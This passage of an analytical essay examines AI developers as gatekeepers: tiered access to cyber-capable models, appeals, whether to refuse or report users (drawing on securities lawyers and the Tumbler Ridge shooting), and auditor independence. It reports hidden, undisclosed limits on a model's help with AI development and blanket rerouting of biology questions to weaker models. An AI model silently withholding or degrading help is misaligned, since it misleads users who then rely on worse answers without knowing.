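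Anthropic defends its biology restrictions similarly. Fable 5 launched with blocks on almost all biology questions, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash because such questions were rerouted to an older model. Anthropic replied in August that it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. By then it had relaxed the blocks on everyday health questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Its own example shows how hard it is to separate good purposes from bad. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

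A biologist whose question goes to Opus instead of Mythos loses only the difference between the two models' answers. In Anthropic's November results for protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the newer Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. If Opus's own safeguards allow the work, the biologist may lose little, but then so would a malicious user, which weakens the argument for switching models.

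Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, then apologized and made the limits visible. A hidden limit makes B larger because honest users don't know to try another model and may rely on a worse answer.

### Tiered access

Vetting customers helps because it changes p. In the earlier example, 0.94% of flagged requests were harmful. After the identity check, 19 harmful requests and 9,499 legitimate ones remain, so the share falls to 0.2%. That is well below the threshold for $5,000 of damage but still above the threshold for $1 million. A more dangerous capability therefore requires stronger evidence about the customer, which is a good reason to have several tiers.

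Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three, all of which include Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
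| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red, so an independent researcher can use Anthropic's strongest model with relaxed safeguards but not OpenAI's. OpenAI reserves another model, GPT-6 Cyber, for Red customers it has approved separately.

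Individuals who test systems by attacking them are the clearest losers, since neither company lets them apply for its higher tiers. New testing firms can also struggle to qualify. Anthropic accepts a testing firm with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have at least two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations, so foreign ones had to wait. Consultants need a second approval from Anthropic to use their access for clients. OpenAI bars the use of Daybreak for outside customers, although it has a separate partner programme. This may hurt small businesses that hire consultants because they have no security staff.

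There are good reasons for some of the obstacles. An identity check establishes who opened an account but not who is using it now, and criminals steal access keys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 individual members have needed a passkey stored on a physical device, as well as a government ID check. The passkey makes a stolen password much less useful. But a volunteer who maintains free software may not want to hand over identity documents to fix it.

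Tiered access also gives developers power over competition among their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It added that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider too dangerous for general release. OpenAI says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, but firms with better contacts could still have an advantage.

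A developer can offer a narrower product to some of the people it denies the full model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software. A scanner is harder to misuse than the full model, so the developer needs less evidence about each customer. But the scanner doesn't help penetration testers, whose job is to carry out attacks.

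### Appeals

Anthropic lets applicants it has turned down reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but its guide mentions no appeal to another reviewer. In August 2026, OpenAI's verification process allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff could not overturn or explain a decision. OpenAI does let customers appeal when it closes an account.

That month OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologized and told those it had emailed to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), one user described losing access on 19 August after it had worked normally the day before. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing OpenAI's identity check but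 still being rejected. Support staff said they could not escalate the rejection. Anthropic had approved the same researcher immediately. Two complaints do not show how often this happens, and a company that hears no appeals will also find it hard to know.

Appeals are probably worth their cost for the lower tiers. Suppose a wrongly rejected researcher loses $5,000 a year, a review costs $100, and 11% of appeals reveal a mistake, about the rate at which appeals against Anthropic's account closures succeeded in the first half of 2026. Each appeal then gains $450 on average, after subtracting the cost of the review. If 1% of those appealing are harmful and the reviewer wrongly admits a fifth of them, the expected damage per appeal is $10 when H is $5,000, but $2,000 when H is $1 million. For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer therefore needs either a much more careful review or a safer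 alternative to offer. Anthropic already offers something like such an alternative by letting applicants to its higher tiers use a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

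## Choosing between refusing, reporting and withdrawing: the record of securities lawyers

A developer that suspects a customer of planning harm can refuse a request, warn the customer's managers, close the account, announce the closure, or tell the authorities. Lawyers who advise companies on securities law, the rules on what companies must tell investors, have faced much the same choice for half a century. They can sometimes block misconduct, because many deals cannot close without a lawyer's written opinion. But they also owe their clients confidentiality, so American law has had to define when they may tell somebody else and when they must.

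### What a lawyer can do

Suppose a lawyer learns that a client is about to publish false accounts. The lawyer has five options, listed here from mildest to most drastic:

1. advise the client to correct the accounts;
2. take the matter to the client's senior officers and then to its board;
3. resign without saying why;
4. resign and let the regulator know that something is wrong, which lawyers call a noisy withdrawal;
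5. tell the regulator what the client has done.

A more drastic step is not always more effective. A lawyer who resigns quietly may do less good than one who stays and persuades the board, because the client can hire another lawyer who knows nothing about the problem. A noisy withdrawal is meant to prevent this while revealing as little as possible.

### How American law chose among the options

In October 1969, lawyers met to complete a merger between National Student Marketing and an insurance group called Interstate. During the meeting, accountants told them that National Student Marketing's latest accounts needed corrections that would turn a reported profit into a loss. The companies completed the merger anyway, without telling Interstate's shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, argued that the lawyers should have tried to stop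 the merger and, if they failed, resigned and warned the shareholders or the SEC. In *SEC v. National Student Marketing* (1978), a federal court held that Interstate's lawyers had aided a fraud by staying silent. The court did not say exactly what they should have done, because they had done nothing to delay the deal.

The SEC went a little further in *Carter and Johnson* (1981). Two lawyers had repeatedly advised the head of National Telephone, a company running out of cash, to tell investors how bad its position was. He ignored them, and they did not go to the board. The SEC cleared both lawyers, partly because the profession had no clear standard. It then announced that a lawyer who knows a client is persistently failing to make required disclosures must take prompt steps to end the failure. Going to the board would normally count as such a step. The SEC warned against resigning too early,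 since a lawyer who has left can no longer influence the client.

In 1992 the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, took a harsher approach. It accused the law firm Kaye Scholer of hiding damaging facts about its client Lincoln Savings from bank examiners, demanded $275 million and froze the firm's assets. Kaye Scholer settled within a week for $41 million, so no court decided whether the firm had a duty to disclose those facts to the examiners.

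After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress directed the SEC, in Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), to require lawyers to report evidence of serious violations to the client company's leaders. The SEC's rules, known as Part 205, took effect in August 2003. A lawyer must first report to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The duty to report applies only when it would be "unreasonable" for a competent lawyer *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. This double negative gives lawyers a lot of room to conclude that they need not report.

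Part 205 also allows, but does not require, a lawyer to tell the SEC without the client's consent to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. In 2002 the SEC had proposed requiring outside lawyers whose warnings went unheeded to resign, notify it within one business day and disown any document they had helped prepare that might be misleading. Lawyers' groups objected that this would destroy clients' trust in their lawyers. The SEC then suggested that the company could announce the lawyer's departure instead, but it adopted neither version.

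The SEC has made little use of Part 205. In 2004 it penalized John Isselmann, general counsel of the manufacturer Electro Scientific Industries, $50,000 for not telling the audit committee about legal advice that undermined the company's accounts. His conduct predated the rules. In March 2022 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, complained that the standards had gone largely unenforced and called for stronger ones.

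The rules may have done more to protect lawyers than to threaten them. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told its audit committee that he suspected bribery in China, and the company later fired him. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $8 million. An appeals court threw out part of the verdict in 2019 but upheld his claim under California law. It took him years to win, so few employees would find his case encouraging, but even fewer would speak up without any protection.

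### Whether company lawyers prevent misconduct

*Executive Lawyers* (2016), by Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu, used difference-in-differences to compare companies that brought a lawyer into senior management with companies that did not. Hiring a lawyer was associated with a 50% fall in compliance breaches and a 32% fall in breaches of monitoring duties. Companies may hire a senior lawyer as part of a wider effort to behave better, so the lawyer may not deserve all the credit. Huang also cites the study for the finding that incentive pay weakens lawyers' reasons to monitor their colleagues, but that companies struggle to attract competent lawyers without it.

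*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (2011), by Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor, examines a narrower power. Some companies require executives to get the general counsel's approval before trading the company's shares. Executives at those companies made substantially smaller profits from their trades, which suggests that they traded less on inside information. This power is unusually easy for the general counsel to use, because the executive has to ask first and the lawyer can just say no.

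Accounts are harder for lawyers to police. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam found more aggressive accounting at companies with highly paid general counsel. Companies that want to push the limits may pay more for a lawyer who knows where those limits are, or high pay may make the lawyer more accommodating. Together, the studies suggest that lawyers restrain misconduct, most clearly when the client cannot perform a specific act without them.

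None of them tests reporting to a regulator.

### Why confidentiality can prevent harm

Langenbucher's cited critics include Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen, who asked in 2003 whether lawyers could have a role in preventing future Enrons. They object that a lawyer often sees too little to recognize a fraud, and a duty to report doesn't help if nobody knows enough to report. A company can hire one law firm for a loan, another for a share sale and a third for tax advice, and each piece may look proper on its own. They also object that clients confide less in a lawyer who may report them, which leaves the lawyer with even less information and fewer chances to talk the client out of a fraud.

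This can make reporting counterproductive. Suppose 100 companies are thinking of misleading investors. If lawyers keep secrets, 60 of the companies discuss the plan with their lawyers, who talk half of them out of it, preventing 30 frauds. If lawyers must report, only 35 companies discuss it, and the threat of a report stops 80% of those, preventing 28 frauds. In this example, reporting prevents more frauds only if at least 38 companies still confide in their lawyers.

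*Collaborative Gatekeepers*, a 2016 paper by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, proposes an answer to the first objection. Lawyers and other gatekeepers would have to report suspicions about their clients to regulators, as banks already do with money laundering. Gatekeepers would not need proof, and a regulator could combine vague suspicions from a client's lawyer and its underwriter. The duty would supplement existing liability. That makes its effects hard to predict, because a gatekeeper might report a client to protect itself and then do nothing else. Banks' excessive reporting is another reason for caution, and the proposal does little about clients who stop confiding.

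AI developers lack information in the same way. A customer can use one developer's model to write code, another's to clean the data and a third's to draft the messages. No developer sees the whole project unless somebody combines what each of them suspects.

### How law enforcement affects blocking and reporting

How the state punishes offenders also affects what gatekeepers do. Huang considers a government that saves money on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more heavily, so that the expected penalty stays the same. A gatekeeper that only blocks wrongdoers then has less reason to make an effort, while one that reports them could have more reason or less.

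Suppose the police catch 20% of offenders, who each pay $1 million. A gatekeeper that fails to stop an offender pays $100,000 if the police catch that offender, so each one it misses costs it $20,000 on average. Now suppose the police catch only 10% and the offenders' penalty doubles to $2 million, while the gatekeeper's stays the same. Offenders still expect to pay $200,000, but the gatekeeper's average cost falls to $10,000. Blocking four offenders a year used to save the gatekeeper $80,000 and now saves it $40,000.

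The heavier penalty adds nothing to blocking, but it makes offenders more afraid of being reported. Some will avoid a gatekeeper known to report, and the gatekeeper can't be liable for clients it never had. If reporting used to expose or deter four offenders, it must now expose or deter more than eight to save the gatekeeper more than before. Huang concludes that whether it does depends on how sensitive offenders are to the penalty and how large the gatekeeper's own liability is. Moving resources from punishment to detection has the opposite effect on blocking, making it more worthwhile, but the effect on reporting remains uncertain.

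A government that wants AI developers to block misuse should therefore be wary of relying on long prison sentences and few investigations. But the gatekeeper model assumes that gatekeepers are liable when they fail. A developer without that liability would need another reason to block misuse.

### What the options look like for an AI developer

A developer has a rough equivalent of each of the lawyer's options.

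| Lawyer | AI developer | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the client | Warn the user, or have the model explain its objection | Ignore the warning |
| Go to the board | Contact the customer's senior management | Carry on, with more people aware of the concern |
| Resign quietly | Refuse requests or close the account | Use another supplier that knows nothing |
| Resign noisily | Announce that service has ended and why | Use another supplier that has had a warning |
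| Report to the regulator | Give evidence to the police or a regulator | Carry on until the authority acts |

A developer can take its concerns to senior management only if the customer is an organization. This could work well with a large company or agency, whose legal department may not know what a junior team is doing with the model. An individual chatbot user has no management above them, so the developer has to choose between warning the user, refusing the request, closing the account and calling the police.

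### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violating its usage policy. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account only after the shooting, according to Global News.

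Some OpenAI employees saw possible warnings of real violence and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. This was escalation inside the gatekeeper, whereas Part 205 concerns escalation inside the client. Escalation inside the gatekeeper depends on its leaders being willing to listen, and they have their own reasons to avoid a difficult decision.

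Closing the account did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who returned had missed it. Closing an account can also prevent the developer from seeing what the person asks next. If the danger seems serious, it may be better to contact the police first and agree with them when to close the account.

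OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a report. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary said that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now. She dated the change to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI seems not to have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed. Rechecking the most serious of them would have been an obvious precaution.

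British Columbia sued OpenAI over a school shooting in September 2026, in a California federal court. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but it depends on what the police would have done with a report made more than seven months before the shooting.

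Confidentiality protects users, but here it also protects OpenAI from scrutiny, because outsiders cannot easily judge whether its old criteria were wrong or its reviewers misapplied them. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give her government the shooter's conversations. The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October the company asked a court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

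Looser criteria will catch more attackers, but they will also lead to more reports about people who would have hurt nobody. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five of those users go on to attack someone. Under strict criteria, the developer reports 100 users to the police, including two of the five. Under looser criteria, it reports 2,000, including four. If the police prevent half of the attacks planned by reported users, the looser criteria prevent one more attack a year, but the developer also reports 1,898 more people who would have hurt nobody. Many people would accept that if a report usually led to a phone call or a visit from a social worker, but they might not if it led to armed officers at the door. A developer therefore needs to know how the police will respond before it can set sensible criteria.

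Users may also become less candid. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on, and some may calm down or accept help as a result. If they expect the police to read the conversation, they may say nothing. Developers, like lawyers, would then lose the chance to dissuade them as well as to report them.

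### What Canada may require

Canada had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The government had already introduced its own bill, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), in June. MediaPolicy.ca expects a parliamentary committee to begin work on amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

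As introduced, the bill's chapter on chatbots requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. This is a useful step between refusing and reporting, though it depends on the user taking the advice. The chapter does not require companies to call the police, but they must submit a safety plan explaining what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often they have done so. The words "if any" apparently allow a company with no criteria to comply by saying so.

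Stronger duties could come later. The bill lets the government make regulations for cases where users express violent intentions, and these could perhaps include a duty to report. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. The Commission could also fine companies that break the Act up to C$20 million or 5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

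The legal clinic CIPPIC argues that enforceable duties are needed because OpenAI has not explained how it will carry out its promises. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that users will censor themselves and that the police may review their conversations. It suggests that the RCMP could count as a crisis service. The bill's wording makes that less alarming, because the chatbot must refer users to the service but need not share their conversations. The fear of excessive reporting is more plausible, since a company that must publish how often it calls the police may worry that the number looks too low.

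### What a developer can report when the use is lawful

The police had an interest in the Tumbler Ridge attacker because mass murder is a crime. But they usually have no legitimate interest in a lawful use, and reporting one to them could harm a customer who has done nothing wrong.

Lawyers have a fairly sensible rule for choosing between withdrawing and reporting. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may drop a client who insists on doing something the lawyer finds repugnant, even if it is legal, but generally may not tell anyone what it was. One exception allows disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, whether or not anyone is breaking the law. An AI developer could adopt the same default. Under it, the developer may stop serving a customer over a lawful use but should not give the authorities that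 customer's name or conversations unless somebody's life or safety is at stake.

The developer can still speak in general terms. If a customer wants to trace a million phone owners through purchased location records, and lawmakers never considered that anyone could, the developer can show them what its models can do with such records without identifying the customer. If lawmakers deliberately permitted the analysis, they already know about it, and the developer can only publish its policy and argue for a different law. If the conversations show that the customer is really looking for a former partner who has fled, the use was never lawful and the developer can go to the police.

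Reporting is least useful when the customer controls the law. A developer that discovers a security service tracking opposition supporters would be reporting it to the government it works for. The better option is probably a noisy withdrawal, in which the developer announces that it has stopped supplying the customer and says what kind of use it objected to. Microsoft did something like this when it cut off the Israeli military unit. The Guardian had already made the surveillance public, so Microsoft revealed little by confirming its reasons. A developer that speaks first may break its contract or a secrecy law, so it should settle what it may disclose before agreeing to supply the customer.

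A developer could also inform the public without naming anyone, by publishing how many agencies asked for bulk tracking and how many it refused. But if it has only one government customer in a country, reporting a refusal there would identify that customer. It would have to combine figures from several countries or wait until it had more cases to report.

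## Keeping the gatekeeper independent of paying customers: the record of auditors

A gatekeeper that drops a client gives up the client's fees. Auditors have long faced this conflict. Publicly traded American companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts, and each company pays its own auditor.

### Why reputation did not restrain Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Together these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. A firm protecting its reputation should have given up that money rather than approve false accounts. But in November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, in accounts that Andersen had approved. Enron went bankrupt the next month. In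 June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had almost no business left.

*Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) collects several explanations for the failure. One is that the partner in charge of an audit has different interests from the firm. If the $52 million is what Andersen gained from keeping Enron for a year, and the $9 billion is what it would lose if the fraud came out, the firm would profit from staying silent only when the chance of discovery was below about 0.6%. A partner who earns $1 million a year and has no other large client might lose $600,000 of that if the client left, and all of it if the fraud came out. That partner would profit from staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was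 below 60%.

An audit firm can protect its independence by letting other partners overrule the one closest to the client. Andersen had experts for this purpose, but in early 2001 it took one of them, Carl Bass, off Enron's accounts after Enron complained about his objections.

Consulting made the conflict worse. According to figures Cunningham cites, the share of accounting firms' revenue that came from selling other services to audit clients rose from 13% in the 1970s to 50% in the 1990s. An auditor's main power is its ability to quit, because a public company must have an auditor, investors notice when one leaves, and the auditor can do without any one client. Quitting became much more expensive once the auditor also sold consulting to the client. When Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted its aggressive accounting but also that its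 fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it.

The consequences of failure also came late. Enron began falsifying its accounts in 1997 and wasn't exposed for four years, while its auditor collected fees every year. Cunningham notes that people tend to give too much weight to immediate rewards, and that an audit partner close to retirement may not expect to still be at the firm when the fraud comes out.

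Even a firm that cares about its reputation may want different reputations with different audiences. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, study outside advisers who help companies obey the law and investigate their own misconduct. These advisers want the public to think them diligent and the managers who hire them to think them lenient. Managers benefit from both reputations, because an adviser with a good public name helps the company get credit with prosecutors, and a lenient one is unlikely to blame the people at the top. Advisers can maintain both because outsiders find it hard to learn what the adviser knew.

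### What the reforms changed

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, hires and dismisses them and sets their fees. The act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting, though not tax advice, to the companies they audit, and requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years. Congress did not adopt bolder proposals, such as making companies change audit firms regularly or having insurers or stock exchanges pay the auditors.

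Auditors did seem to become choosier about clients. More than 1,460 public companies changed auditors in 2003, the most in at least five years, in many cases because the auditor had decided the client was too risky. But Cunningham cites evidence that auditors tended to drop smaller clients, whereas the frauds that led to the act had all happened at large companies.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they inspect because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. *Big Four firms show significant improvement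 in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the board published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2023 rate was unusually high, up from 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse. The PCAOB reports a 2024 rate of 61% among firms that it inspects only every three years and that belong to no global network. In 2025 inspectors also found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they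 examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects the inspector may have changed more than the auditors. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he estimates a one in 14,000 probability that chance alone explains the Big Four's latest improvement. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Over the same period, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, cut the inspector's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, whose rate fell the most. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed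 out of decisions about the firm.

Inspecting auditors helps only if the inspectors are themselves independent. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) provides more evidence of a softer regulator. In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that inspection findings abroad rose slightly in the latest annual survey by the international association of audit regulators. But Kramer admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) also describes a staff report, published two months after the reports came out, that found improvement across a broad range of firms. The 8% could therefore reflect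 better audits, weaker inspections or both.

### Who detects corporate fraud

Inspection rates measure how carefully auditors work, which may not match how much fraud they find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of the detections, the media with 13%, industry regulators with 13%, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. The figures probably understate what auditors do, because they leave out cases where an auditor made a client correct its accounts before publication. Even so, employees and the media, who had no formal duty to look for fraud, each detected more of these cases than the auditors whom companies paid to check their books.

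Money seems to explain part of the pattern. In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies do much of their business with the government, and an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

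The same researchers later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. All of Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors in 2002, when investors and regulators were already suspicious of them. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would indicate how much normally stays hidden. Suppose investigators find fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients and at 3% of other companies. If the added scrutiny exposed all the fraud at the former clients, investigators normally find only a third of the companies that commit fraud.

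*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that only a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the new scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed some frauds, the hidden share is even larger. The 10% figure would be too high if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, but an earlier study by Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found that its large clients had to correct their accounts about as often as those of other big audit firms.

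### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors can become more honest comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. Auditors who cheat can lose their licence, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

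The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
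4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the plants, where a false reading was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they had wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

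The share of false passes was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower at plants under the new system. Auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit, which suggests that some cheating continued.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the average reduction was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard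 deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

The experiment isolates the effect of the whole package, because plants were chosen at random to receive it. It cannot separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat visits, since every plant in the new system got all three. The researchers thought some of these measures would fail on their own. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

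The study also gives a little evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the package, the accuracy bonuses and the repeat visits. When the bonuses began in the second year, auditors at the plants under the new system suddenly reported more pollution, although their readings had been falling until then. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants after one of their clients among those plants had received a repeat visit. The new system did not simply attract more honest people, because some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new system.

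### An auditor that also sets the limit

An AI developer has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors, because it earns money from the customers whose uses it judges. It has a second conflict because it also writes the rules. An auditor who wants to please a polluting plant has to falsify a reading, which somebody may discover, but a developer can please a customer without dishonesty by changing its policy or granting an exception.

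A large developer depends less on any single customer than a small audit firm does, but the employee who manages its biggest account may be in much the same position as Andersen's partner. The developer as a whole may also be more tempted to drop a rule than to make an exception for one customer, because dropping a rule against military work would open the whole military market rather than bring in a single arms manufacturer's contract.

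Private exceptions would also let a developer have two reputations, like the advisers Eckstein and Shapira describe. The developer could reassure the public with its published policy while giving important customers much more freedom in their contracts, and outsiders who read only the policy would not notice.

### How usage policies changed from 2024 to 2026

Several developers have relaxed limits on lawful uses since the start of 2024. The table lists five prominent cases and one in which a developer gave up revenue. Google changed the principles for its own AI work, which are broader than a usage policy.

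| Date | Developer | Change | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on weapons | Clearer rules, and room for national-security work such as cyber defence |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Its general rules would block some beneficial government work |
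| November 2024 | Meta | Let American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models | Supporting American security and leadership in open models |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped a promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower ones on deception and voter targeting | The broad ban blocked legitimate research, education and writing |
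| September 2025 | Anthropic | Refused service to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate | Such owners could pose legal and security risks |

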